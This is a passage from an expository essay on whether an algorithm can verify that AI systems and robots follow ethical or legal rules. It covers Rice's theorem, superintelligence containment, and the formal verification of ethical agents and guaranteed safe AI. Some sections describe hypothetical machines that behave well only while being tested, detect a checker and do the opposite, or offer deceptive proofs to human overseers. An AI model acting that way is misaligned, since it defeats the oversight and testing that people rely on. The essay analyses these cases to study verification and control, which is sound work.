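The proof resembles the one for Leak. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Choose a program M that has the property, and write a new program that first runs T on I and then does whatever M does. If T halts on I, the new program behaves like M and has the property. Otherwise, it loops forever on every input and lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore also determine whether T halts on I.

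Each condition of the theorem matters, as these examples illustrate.

| Question | Does Rice's theorem apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is an arbitrary program longer than a million characters? | No | The property concerns the text, and a computer can count characters |
| Does an arbitrary program behave in a way that some program could behave? | No | The property is trivial, because every program has it |
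| Does an arbitrary program ever output a racial slur? | Yes | The property concerns behaviour, and some programs have it while others do not |
| Does this medication reminder program ever show a wrong message? | No | The question concerns one program, not every program |

Alfonseca and colleagues leave out one of these conditions when they summarise the theorem. They write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) is undecidable. If that were literally true, no algorithm could count the rules in a machine's instruction table. The omission does not affect their result about harm, which they prove directly from the halting problem.

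No algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same way. If a company replaces an approved system with a faster version, neither the company nor its regulator can rely on a universal test to confirm that the new version behaves like the old one.

### Standards of behaviour for agents

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies Rice's theorem to agents that act and perceive in turn. The record of everything an agent has done and perceived so far is its history. Jilk represents a standard of behaviour as a set G, which contains all the histories that count as good. An agent has a policy P, which determines its next action P(h) from its history h. The agent meets the standard if, for every good history h and every possible next perception x,

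(h, P(h), x) ∈ G

An agent meets an ethical standard if, whenever its history so far is good, its next action keeps that history good whatever happens next. Jilk considers standards that are non-trivial, meaning that some histories are good and some are not, and viable, meaning that an agent with a good history always has a good action available. He infers that no algorithm can tell, for every agent, whether it meets such a standard.

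The proof has a gap because Jilk's definition of viability requires a good action for each possible next perception, but the agent has to act before it knows what it will perceive. Suppose a standard requires an assistant to guess the user's next word. One of the possible guesses is always right, so the standard counts as viable, but no agent can be sure of making that guess. Since no agent meets the standard, a checker that always outputs "no" would be correct. The theorem does hold when a computer can apply the standard and whether an action is good doesn't depend on what happens next, as with a rule against sending records to unapproved addresses.

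Jilk allows that people may still be able to prove that a particular agent meets a standard, and the proof is easy for an agent that never acts. For a complicated agent, developers would have to redo the proof whenever they changed the code. If the agent learns, the proof would also have to cover every history it might learn from.

### Superintelligence and legal compliance

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether people could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a function Harm(R, D), which determines whether program R will harm humans when given input D, and a function Control(R, D), which lets R run only if R will not harm humans. No function Harm can work for every R and D, because it would solve the halting problem. Control depends on Harm, so they conclude that containment is "incomputable".

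To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input can include any program, and that it has at least one way of harming humans. They think this is unavoidable in a machine meant to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputes this in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

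Today's general assistants partly fit the assumption, because many of them can write code and run code that users supply. No algorithm can predict, for every piece of code a user might submit, whether running it without limits would break a rule. But the operator can impose limits. If submitted code may run for only ten minutes, the operator can first run it in isolation for ten minutes, with the same data, and see what it does. Or the operator can cut the code off from the internet so that it cannot send records anywhere.

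The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues uses a single fixed program, which takes T and I as input, runs T on I and then harms humans. No algorithm can tell, for every input, whether this program will cause harm. But it is easy to tell that the program is unsafe to release, because it causes harm whenever someone gives it a T that halts on I. A regulator could ban it without predicting what it will do on each input.

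Press coverage made the result sound broader. The Max Planck Society's headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, presented a theorem about all programs as a prediction about future machines. The article's text was closer to the theorem, stating that no "single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would cause harm.

Brennan's argument about legal compliance is also based on the halting problem, and it applies to AI systems running "any allowed input". The word "allowed" suggests that a regulator could partly solve the problem by restricting the inputs. A system that accepts only a patient's date of birth and a choice from ten medicines is much easier to check than one that accepts any text.

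### Robots that always respond

A robot or a chat assistant is supposed to keep running, so people don't usually ask whether it halts. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, point out that Rice's theorem does not apply directly to robots, because they interact with their surroundings and always respond in finite time. Leak would not qualify as a robot program, because it might get stuck in step 1 and never respond.

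Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann ask whether an observer could use an algorithm to tell, for any robot, whether its actions will always satisfy a given property, such as being ethical or legal. In their model, a robot repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. The observer can read the robot's program and watch its behaviour for any finite period.

No algorithm can tell, for every robot with unlimited memory, whether it will always behave ethically. The proof starts with a robot that always does so and a modified set of actions that would sometimes be unethical. It then combines both in a new robot. In each cycle, the new robot acts ethically and runs 100 steps of a separate computation in the background. If the computation ever finishes, the robot switches permanently to the modified actions. This robot always responds on time, but it stays ethical forever only if the background computation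 never halts. An algorithm that could recognise ethical robots would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The robot needs unlimited memory because the background computation may have to store more and more intermediate results. A real robot has a fixed amount of memory, which makes it a finite-state system that an algorithm could in principle check completely.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, extend the result to a version of Rice's theorem for robots. Every cycle now has a fixed limit on the number of steps, and a robot that exceeds the limit does nothing for that cycle. Their proof covers two kinds of rule:

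- If a robot that does nothing forever would satisfy the rule, they take a robot that breaks the rule and keep it idle until a background computation halts.
- If a robot that does nothing forever would break the rule, as with a rule that a rescue robot must answer every alarm, they take an obedient robot and make it permanently idle when the background computation halts.

Either way, the new robot breaks the rule only if the computation halts. The proof requires that behavior that breaks the rule still breaks it when the robot sits idle first, and that if doing nothing forever breaks the rule, it still does so after earlier activity. A rule against leaking records meets both conditions, but a rule requiring at least one reminder fails the second, because a robot could send one, stop forever and still comply. The robots must also be able to run any computation, on their own processors or through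 an outside computer that reports back.

### Robots that can consult the checker

Another of Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's results covers robots with limited memory and does not use the halting problem. In it, one robot sends another an instruction meant to influence it. In some situations, such as at a traffic light or in an operating theatre, the sender could send either an ethical or an unethical instruction. The observer has a module that receives both robots' programs, along with the state and situation of the robot about to get the instruction, and has to predict whether the instruction will be ethical.

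Now suppose the sending robot can use the module too. Before it sends an instruction to a robot with the same program as its own, it runs the module to predict what it will send. If the module predicts an ethical instruction, the robot sends the unethical one, and vice versa, so the prediction is wrong either way. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that no module small and fast enough for a robot to use can always predict correctly, and that no module at all can do so if robots have no memory limit. This holds even if the module is not a computer program, because the proof doesn't depend on how the module works.

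The result depends heavily on the robot's access to the module. The proof does not cover a factory inspector who keeps the module on a computer that the robots cannot reach. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also require the module to answer "yes" or "no" every time, so a module that could report "cannot predict" would avoid the contradiction. They also assume that anyone may write robot programs that do the opposite of what the module predicts, but a regulator could ban robots that contain such code.

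Wiedermann and van Leeuwen think their results rule out an "ethical governor", a component that stops a robot from acting unethically as it runs. That conclusion seems too strong. The module in the limited-memory proof has to predict the instruction from the robots' programs. A governor could instead inspect the instruction after the robot has chosen it, and block an unethical one before it goes out. The contrary robot could not evade this check by doing the opposite of a prediction, because the governor makes none. Jilk describes such a device and expects it to be fairly simple to build if a computer can apply the ethical standard.

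Their advice on writing rules is also doubtful. They suggest that the problem disappears if ethical laws leave no room for alternative opinions, and give the example of a car required always to put its passengers' survival first. But a car could either obey or break that rule, so the property is still non-trivial by their own definition, and the proof still applies.

The 2022 paper also considers a verifier that reads a robot's program, interacts with the robot for as long as needed, and then gives a verdict. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen describe a robot that behaves well during the test, then breaks the rule if it passed and never breaks it if it failed, so either verdict is wrong.

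This proof requires the robot to find out the verdict, and a careful tester might prevent that. But a machine can mislead testers without knowing the verdict. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only then. The cars passed their tests for years before researchers measured their emissions on the road. Someone who had read and understood the code could have found the fault without driving the car, so access to a program is valuable even though no method can analyse every program.

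### Could a machine face an undecidable moral choice?

A different argument, from Englert and colleagues, uses a trolley problem in which a robot must check somebody else's program to make a moral choice. An engineer with a criminal past, who claims to have reformed, has written software to control a railway switch, and she gives the robot the complete code. If the software would ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working, the robot should keep her in custody. Otherwise, it should release her and let her install the software.

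One choice is clearly right, nothing is random, and the robot has all the information, but no algorithm can make the right choice for every program the engineer might have written. This holds even if she promises that the software always finishes quickly, in time proportional to the length of its input. The software could run a hidden computation for one step per character of input and misdirect the trolley if the computation halts by then. It would always finish quickly, but whether any input could cause a crash would depend on whether the hidden computation ever halts.

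An obvious reply is to give the robot a deadline, so that it takes a default action if it has not found an answer after an hour. Englert and colleagues deliberately set no deadline, and they note that adding one makes the robot's task harder. They are right that a deadline cannot make the robot infallible, but it does ensure that the robot decides, and the default may be reasonable. For example, the robot could release the engineer and leave the old manual switch in place until someone has verified the software. The scenario excludes this option because it requires the robot, if it releases her, to let her install the software.

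In the scenario, whether the robot counts as ethical also depends on whether its choice matches a fact it may be unable to discover. But if a human guard examined the code carefully, found nothing wrong and released the engineer, most people would not call her immoral for missing a fault that no expert could have found.

Humans probably face the same limit, though Englert and colleagues make no claim about human guards. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical process can. If this is true and human thought is a physical process, no person could always make the right choice either. The thesis is unproven, and some philosophers doubt that it covers the mind. But nobody has shown that humans can solve the halting problem, so the scenario gives no reason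 to prefer a human guard.

Passamonti also relies on the halting problem. He reduces moral problems to "algorithmic moral questions", which ask whether an action x has a moral property P. Drawing on research in moral psychology, he adds the constraint that x must be consistent with all the agent's earlier moral commitments. He then argues that a machine that has learned its principles from data is never guaranteed to reach an answer. In his example, a military drone might fail to decide between two actions. Since he thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in every case, he concludes that such a machine is not a moral agent.

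The halting problem does not support this conclusion. No method can predict, for every program, whether it will halt, but programmers can easily write a program for moral decisions that always does. For example, a drone's program could compare a proposed strike with a list of 50 prohibitions, one at a time, and halt at the end of the list. Anyone can see from the code that this program will finish, although Passamonti writes that the only way to find out whether a program will reach an answer is to run it.

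Checking for consistency can be harder. If the commitments are simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", an algorithm can always determine whether they are consistent, although it may take a long time. If they are in a richer logical language that can generalise about all people or all actions, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every set of commitments. Passamonti would need to show that a moral agent must use such a language and must settle every question that can be expressed in it, but his argument establishes neither.

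It is also a poor fit for the machines he has in mind, which learn from examples. Today's language models are machines of this kind. A typical model performs at most a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, and its developers limit the length of the answer, so it always stops, although its answer may be wrong or incomplete.

A deadline with a default action would deal with any remaining case. If the drone has not decided within ten seconds, it does not fire. This will sometimes be the wrong choice, but people also run out of time and make mistakes, and nobody concludes that they are not moral agents. Choosing the default is harder. Not firing is usually the safer choice for a drone, but a smart home that cannot decide whether there is a fire may have no safe option.

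Deadlines do not help predict a machine's long-term behaviour, however. Every robot in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's 2022 model has a deadline in each cycle and does nothing if it misses the deadline, yet no algorithm can tell, for every such robot, whether it will eventually break a rule.

### Does Rice's theorem cover being moral?

Fox objects to how Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem. He argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether arbitrary machines have traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, so it is not necessarily impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is moral. He agrees that a general test is impossible for some of the things people might want from machines, so the dispute is over which traits the theorem covers.

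Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "moral" means. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price only because honesty is good for business. If morality depends on motives, as this example suggests, two machines could behave identically yet differ in whether they are moral. Being moral would then not be a semantic property, and Rice's theorem would not apply. A test might still be impossible, but proving that would require a different argument.

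Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not cover every trait people care about, but if being moral means never breaking a stated rule, a universal checker is still impossible. The argument about Leak starts from the halting problem and does not use Rice's theorem. Considering only intelligent machines would not help either. A programmer could take an intelligent machine that obeys the rule and, without making it any less intelligent, add a background computation and make the machine break the rule if the computation halts.

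### All programs and one program

The proofs show that every checker fails on some program, but a program that one checker gets wrong may be judged correctly by another. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) blur this difference. They survey dozens of impossibility results, put Rice's theorem and the unverifiability of robot ethics among the limits on deduction, and conclude that such limits rule out "100%-guarantees" for security. This conclusion holds only for a method meant to cover every possible system.

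A mathematical competition called the busy beaver shows how people can settle individual cases without a general method. The aim is to find the Turing machine with a given number of states that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it halts. No algorithm can do this for every number of states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote about the competition, researchers believed that about 40 five-state machines would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that every five-state machine that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps. Its members used several general techniques and wrote individual proofs for the hardest machines.

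Undecidability limits what can be proved about individual programs, but only relative to a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. For any reliable proof system, there are programs that obey the records rule but cannot be proved to obey it within that system. Suppose instead that one reliable system could prove the compliance of every compliant program. A computer could then check any program by searching simultaneously for a proof that it complies and for an input that makes it leak records. One of the searches would always succeed, so the computer would be a universal checker, which is impossible.

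Stronger axioms may be enough to prove that one of these programs complies. The known examples are mostly artificial, such as a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and leaks the records if it finds one. Neither the halting problem nor Rice's theorem shows that a bank's payment agent is one of these programs.

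## Can a particular system be proved to act within ethical rules?

No universal checker exists, but a bank with one payment agent only needs a proof about that agent, and the developers can design the agent to make that proof easy to find. Engineers have long built software this way, and since the early 2010s a few researchers have applied the approach to ethical rules.

### Building a system to pass the check

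A rule might forbid a system from sending a patient's records to an address she has not approved. A regulator could require every instruction that sends data to come directly after an instruction that checks the address against her approved list and stops the program if the address is missing. A simple verifier can confirm this by reading the code. Any program that passes obeys the rule, provided that the list is correct, that the program cannot alter the list or its own code, and that the computer has no other way to send data.

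This verifier is sound but incomplete. Leak, the program from the undecidability proof, runs another program T and then sends records to an unapproved address. If T never halts, Leak never sends anything and so obeys the rule, but the verifier rejects it because nothing checks the address. By Rice's theorem, if a verifier for such a rule is sound and always gives an answer, it must reject some harmless programs. Developers can usually fix these rejections easily by adding the missing check and resubmitting the program.

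Regulators can make undecidability less of an obstacle by making developers responsible for submitting code that passes a check, rather than trying to judge whatever code developers write. Programmers who use Java, a widely used language, already work this way. Its compiler rejects any program in which it cannot establish that every local variable has a value before the program uses it. Some of the rejected programs would have run correctly, and programmers rewrite a few lines to make them pass.

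A neural network has no lines of code that a developer can rewrite in this way, but the developer can put the address check between the network and the outside world. The proof then holds for any address the network produces, and nobody has to understand how the network computed it.

### Proven parts, a fallback answer and a time limit

In a 2024 preprint, which became a journal article in 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed building systems from proven operations. Designers may combine the operations only in ways that preserve the proven property. The preprint's example is running time. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers also finishes after a fixed amount.

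A program can break ethical rules even if each of its operations is harmless alone. For example, one operation might read a patient's records and another might post text on a public forum. A program that performs one after the other could publish the patient's records. Proving that combinations of operations are safe may therefore be harder than proving that each operation is safe.

Melo and colleagues also assume a judge, a program that takes an input and the system's output and determines whether the output is acceptable. If the system always finishes and its inputs have a fixed length, a computer could in principle try every input and run the judge on each output. But even if inputs are only 100 characters long, at eight bits each, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs.

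An easier method is to run the judge on each answer before the system gives it, and replace any answer the judge rejects with a fixed, acceptable one. The combined system then never gives an answer that the judge would reject. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more computing time and that the substitutes may make the system less accurate. They consider the judge itself the main practical difficulty. For a general assistant, somebody would have to write a program that recognises every kind of manipulation or bad advice. The fixed answer also has to be acceptable for every input, including a user's description of a heart attack, where "I can't help with that" would be a poor reply.

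An agent adds another problem because it runs the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues would force the whole agent to halt, for example with a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps. Limiting each cycle separately would not be enough. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's robots have such a limit, yet no algorithm can predict the long-term behaviour of all of them.

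Forced halting limits what an agent can do. One that must stop after an hour cannot watch over a patient for a year. Its operator could restart it every hour, but if each run reads notes left by the previous one, the series of runs is again a loop with no limit. Forced halting makes it possible in principle to determine whether an agent acts ethically, but the agent could still do harm before it stops. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to complete that many.

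### Checking every state of a small program

Model checking is a method of proof in which a computer explores every state a system can reach and compares each one with the specification. For example, one version of the medication reminder program handles a single dose. It shows a message when the dose is due and removes the message when the patient presses a button to report that she has taken it. The specification is that the program must never show the message after she has reported taking the dose.

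| State | Is the dose due? | Has she reported taking it? | Message | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Off | She presses the button (go to B), or the dose falls due (go to C) |
| B | No | Yes | Off | The dose falls due (go to D) |
| C | Yes | No | On | She presses the button (go to E) |
| D | Yes | Yes | On | She presses the button (go to E) |
| E | Yes | Yes | Off | Nothing further |

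State D breaks the specification. The model checker reports the path A, B, D, in which the patient takes her dose early, presses the button and later gets a reminder anyway. She might then take a second dose. A tester who never thought of pressing the button early would have missed this fault.

The programmer fixes the fault by making the program check for an earlier report before showing the message. State B now leads to E, and nothing leads to D. The model checker confirms that the four remaining states meet the specification, which proves that no order of events can produce the fault. But the proof assumes that every press of the button is a true report. If the patient's grandson presses it while playing, the program won't show the message and she may miss her dose, even though the program has met its specification.

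### An aircraft that ranks its options

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used model checking on software that makes ethical choices for an uncrewed aircraft. The software is a rational agent, the field's term for a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "an aircraft is approaching", and may be false. The agent's ordinary plans comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. If those plans run out or fail, the agent gets others from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate.

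Every concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a more serious violation. The agent chooses the plan whose worst violation has the lowest rank. If the worst violations are equally serious, it compares how many violations each plan has at each rank.

In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft follows. The planner then offers three plans.

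| Plan | Possible violations, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Breaking the rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | Breaking the 500-foot rule on low flying (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left and, if that fails too, returns to base. To check its choices, the researchers allowed the other aircraft to appear or disappear at any moment and had a model checker explore every sequence that could result. They proved four properties, one for each concern. Together these show that the agent picks a plan that violates a concern only if every plan it has not yet tried violates a concern at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

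The four properties do not prove that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. All four would still hold if the agent tried the emergency landing before returning to base, because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft, the most serious concern on the list. The landing is the worse choice, since it also risks two other violations. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind could prove that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. Researchers who write such properties by hand may leave one out. Mermet, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, instead derives them from the rule that ranks the moral rules.

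A mistake in the ranking itself would be harder to catch. In another aircraft scenario, an uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards an aircraft with people on board. According to the paper's text, it turns left. But the printed program lists the ranks in reverse, with damage to the uncrewed aircraft as the most serious violation and hitting the other aircraft as the least. This is probably a misprint. If the agent ran the program as printed, it would continue towards the other aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had followed its ethical policy.

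*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the fuller account, claims that the agent provably chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof therefore depends on what the agent believes. If a sensor misses the approaching aircraft, the agent has no belief about it and takes no action to avoid it. The proof also relies on the planner's labels. In the earlier study, the researchers wrote a special planner for each scenario and supplied the labels themselves.

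### A robot that predicts consequences

A program could instead predict the consequences itself. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a consequence engine, which simulates each action available to a robot and scores the outcomes. It first keeps the actions least harmful to people and then, of those, the ones least harmful to the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

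Winfield and other colleagues had already tried the idea on small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans heading for a hole. The ethical robot could save a "human" by moving into its path so that it turned away. It succeeded every time with one human, but when there were two, it saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%.

A model checker needs a finite number of states, so the researchers replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid. The robot could reach any square in one move, while each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but it could not prove that the humans were safe, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human who was about to fall.

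The researchers therefore proved a conditional property. If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human never falls into the hole. This held for both humans, but when the researchers used a second tool to calculate probabilities, they found that one of the humans fell in 71.9% of the time. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, because no square that it could safely reach was closer to its goal. From there it had no safe path when that human got into danger. Someone who read only the proved property might think that the robot protected both humans well.

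The engine could not have avoided this, because it simulates only one action at a time and cannot detect when a harmless move now will leave only harmful ones later. Its priorities are also absolute, so a designer cannot program it to let the robot come slightly too close to a person, even if the robot would otherwise be destroyed.

Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16⁴, or 65,536, cases. The engine only selected an action predicted to make a human fall when all the alternatives were predicted to do the same. This result is more general than the grid result because it holds wherever the robot is, but it still depends on the predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a woman will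 stop at the edge of the hole, the engine could let her fall even though it applies its priorities correctly.

### Priorities and absolute prohibitions

*Formal Raising*, published in October 2026, applies a similar ranking to the kinds of choice a language model faces. Each ethical property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 90 for avoiding serious harm, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. To compare two actions, the program finds the highest priority at which they differ and chooses the action with fewer violations at that priority.

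In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, while lying would violate only truthfulness, so the program lies. Nobody had to write an exception for lying to attackers. The numbers only rank the properties, so a priority of 100 does not mean that life matters twice as much as truth. If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports that its rules do not decide between them, and a person can choose.

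The ban on discrimination is a hard constraint, so it overrides this order of priorities. In the published version, protecting life is not a hard constraint, so the program would choose an action that endangers a life over one that discriminates. If "discrimination" includes any use of age, the program would reject a plan to vaccinate elderly people first during an epidemic, even if the alternative would probably lead to deaths. A verifier would find no fault, because the program does what its rules require. *Formal Raising* offers its priorities only as an illustration, and writing them down helps people notice such consequences and change the rules.

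Yes-or-no labels also don't record how serious a violation is. An action that endangers one person and an action that endangers a thousand both count as a single violation of protecting life. If the two actions also tie on everything else ranked above privacy, the program could choose to endanger the thousand to keep one person's address secret. The aircraft agent also ignores how serious a violation is.

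Rules about the order of events suit this method better. *Formal Raising* proposes, for instance, that a dangerous action must come after valid authorisation from a person. A bank could apply such a rule to large payments. The software would need only a reliable record of who approved what, whereas a rule against manipulation would require it to interpret a conversation.

### Errors in the description

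All these proofs concern the choice a program makes once it has a description of its situation. They don't cover errors in that description. With narrow AI, engineers can often measure how common these errors are. They might find that a sensor misses one approaching aircraft in 10,000, and combine that figure with the proof to bound the failure rate. Measuring errors is much harder for a label such as "manipulative" in a general assistant, because careful people will disagree about which conversations deserve it.

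In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully verify a complex system. One reason is that such systems usually contain components that learn, and standard methods of proof need a symbolic representation of what those components have learned. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks directly, but the difficulty rises steeply with the size of the network. The other reason is that complete systems have too many possible states to check, even when they contain no learned parts.

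But Charisi and colleagues think engineers can still prove things about a system's core and its outputs under particular circumstances, and can test the rest. Tests are less exhaustive than a proof but can include real sensors and streets. The researchers recommend stating clearly how much of a system has been verified, so that a regulator, manufacturer or user can decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For the bank's agent, the developers might prove that no large payment leaves without approval and rely on tests for the advice it gives to customers. Advertising the whole agent as "verified" would then mislead the bank.

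### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious research programme aims to extend proof to very capable systems. David Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
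- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

An invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose a general assistant can adjust a patient's insulin pump. Her blood glucose reads 10 millimoles per litre, but the sensor may be wrong by 1 in either direction. According to the world model, each unit of insulin lowers her glucose by at least 1 and at most 4. The specification is that insulin must not take her below 4. In the worst case, her true level is 9 and a dose of d units lowers it by 4d, so the dose is safe if

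9 − 4d ≥ 4

which means that d can be at most 1.25 units. The verifier only has to check the dose that the assistant proposes, and the proof works however the assistant arrived at it.

The world model in this example leaves out almost everything about the patient's body. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows this, because a model needs only as much detail as the specification and the use require. Where the modellers are unsure, they can assume a wider range of effects than they expect. A system that is safe across the whole range is safe for the true effect, as long as the range includes it.

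Such caution can rule out every useful action. High blood glucose is also dangerous, so suppose the specification adds that the dose must bring her level down to 8 or lower. Her true level might be 11 and each unit might lower it by only 1, so guaranteeing this would take at least 3 units. The dose must also be at most 1.25 units, so no dose can meet both requirements. The assistant would have to ask a doctor, or the modellers would have to learn more about how this patient responds to insulin.

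A guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the verifier proves that the chance of harm is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the actual risk could be much higher. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* permits a set of world models instead of one, so a developer could require a dose to be safe in several rival models of the patient, though this helps only if at least one of them is right.

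### Checking a proof from an untrusted program

For complicated systems, people may be unable to find the proofs themselves. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI hope that capable AI systems will find them. Relying on a powerful AI for evidence that AI is safe need not be circular, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever found it, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

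The corrected reminder program illustrates the difference. A capable AI might propose the following statement: "Whenever the patient has reported taking the dose, the message is off." To show that it always holds, the AI supplies three steps:

1. At the start, the message is off, so the statement is true.
2. When the dose falls due, the program shows the message only if there is no report, so the statement stays true.
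3. When the patient presses the button, the program removes any message, so the statement stays true.

Since nothing else can change the state, the statement is true forever. Finding a suitable statement can take great ingenuity when a program has millions of possible states, but checking the steps requires no ingenuity. A small program can do it by confirming that each step follows from the code and a few rules of logic. If the AI had offered the same proof for the faulty version, the checker would have rejected step 2, whether the AI was mistaken or trying to deceive people.

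Mathematicians and engineers already use checkers like this. One of the largest proofs about software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part that controls the rest of the system). Researchers completed the main proof in 2009. It covers about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. The tool that checked the proof uses a small core to check every logical step.

Even with a proof checker, people must still trust the specification and the world model. An AI that cannot get a false proof past the checker might still supply a world model that leaves out a danger. *Formal Raising* suggests that a language model could draft formal rules from policy documents, then software would check the rules for consistency and human experts would approve them. That seems workable for a few dozen rules, but experts reviewing a million-line world model could easily miss an omission.

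### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson criticised such programmes in 2024, arguing that a proof applies to a model, whereas people want a guarantee about the physical world. He doubted that anyone could model the processes behind the most serious risks, or measure their starting conditions, accurately enough for a proof to be worth much. The insulin example uses one number and one well-studied drug. To prove that an AI's designs for new proteins will never harm anyone, researchers would need a model of how every such protein behaves in every human body.

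One reply is that engineers rarely need a complete model. They prove that a bridge can carry its load without describing every atom, by assuming weaker steel and heavier lorries than they expect. The cautious ranges in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* follow the same reasoning. This works for bridges because engineers know which quantities matter and roughly how large they can get, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a new protein or a persuasive conversation might cause harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its research directions but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

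Another reply is to avoid the difficult modelling by restricting what the AI can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes verifiable program synthesis, in which developers extract part of what an AI has learned and turn it into ordinary code that they can verify. It compares the AI to a physicist who could write a program for steering a rocket but could not write down how she recognises her mother's face. The method therefore captures only some of a system's abilities.

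Dickson's objection is strongest where harm can happen in many poorly understood ways, and these replies do little to answer it there. The replies are more convincing where an AI can affect the world only through something simple, such as a dose, a payment or a file. A general assistant also affects people through what it tells them, and no existing model of human beings could be used to prove that its advice will never hurt anyone.

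By late 2026, proof was still far from covering an entire general assistant. *Formal Raising* describes verifying the internals of arbitrary language models as "unrealistic with current techniques". It recommends instead specifying the parts around the model, including its use of tools and memory, and combining proofs about those parts with statistical evidence about the model.

Even so, people may be able to guarantee some of what a general assistant produces. If a patient asks it for medication reminders, it could write a small reminder program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A trusted checker could confirm the proof before the program runs. The patient would then have a guarantee about the reminders, but not about the assistant's answer if she asked whether to double the dose.

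## Is general AI harder to assure in principle than narrow AI?

Developers can prove far more about a reminder program than about a general assistant's advice. Whether people can assure narrow AI but not general AI, even in principle, depends on what makes a system general. Different authors have pointed to its computing power, the range of its tasks and whether it has a mind.

### Computing power

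In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims that only narrow AI can have a lasting safety certificate. The paper is a single-author preprint posted in June 2026, so its arguments need careful checking.

He first defines a narrow AI system as one that works within a mathematical theory so limited that an algorithm can settle every question in it. For example, Alfred Tarski found such an algorithm for the basic arithmetic of the real numbers. A general system has to add and multiply whole numbers and reason about them. This is enough to express any computation, so some questions in its theory are undecidable. Later in the preprint, he instead defines a narrow system as one that has stopped changing what it computes.

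These definitions conflict. Many office printers accept documents in PostScript, a full programming language. If we ignore memory limits, no algorithm can tell, for every PostScript file, whether the printer would ever finish the page. The printer is therefore general by the first definition, although it does only one job. It is narrow by the second, because the program inside it never changes.

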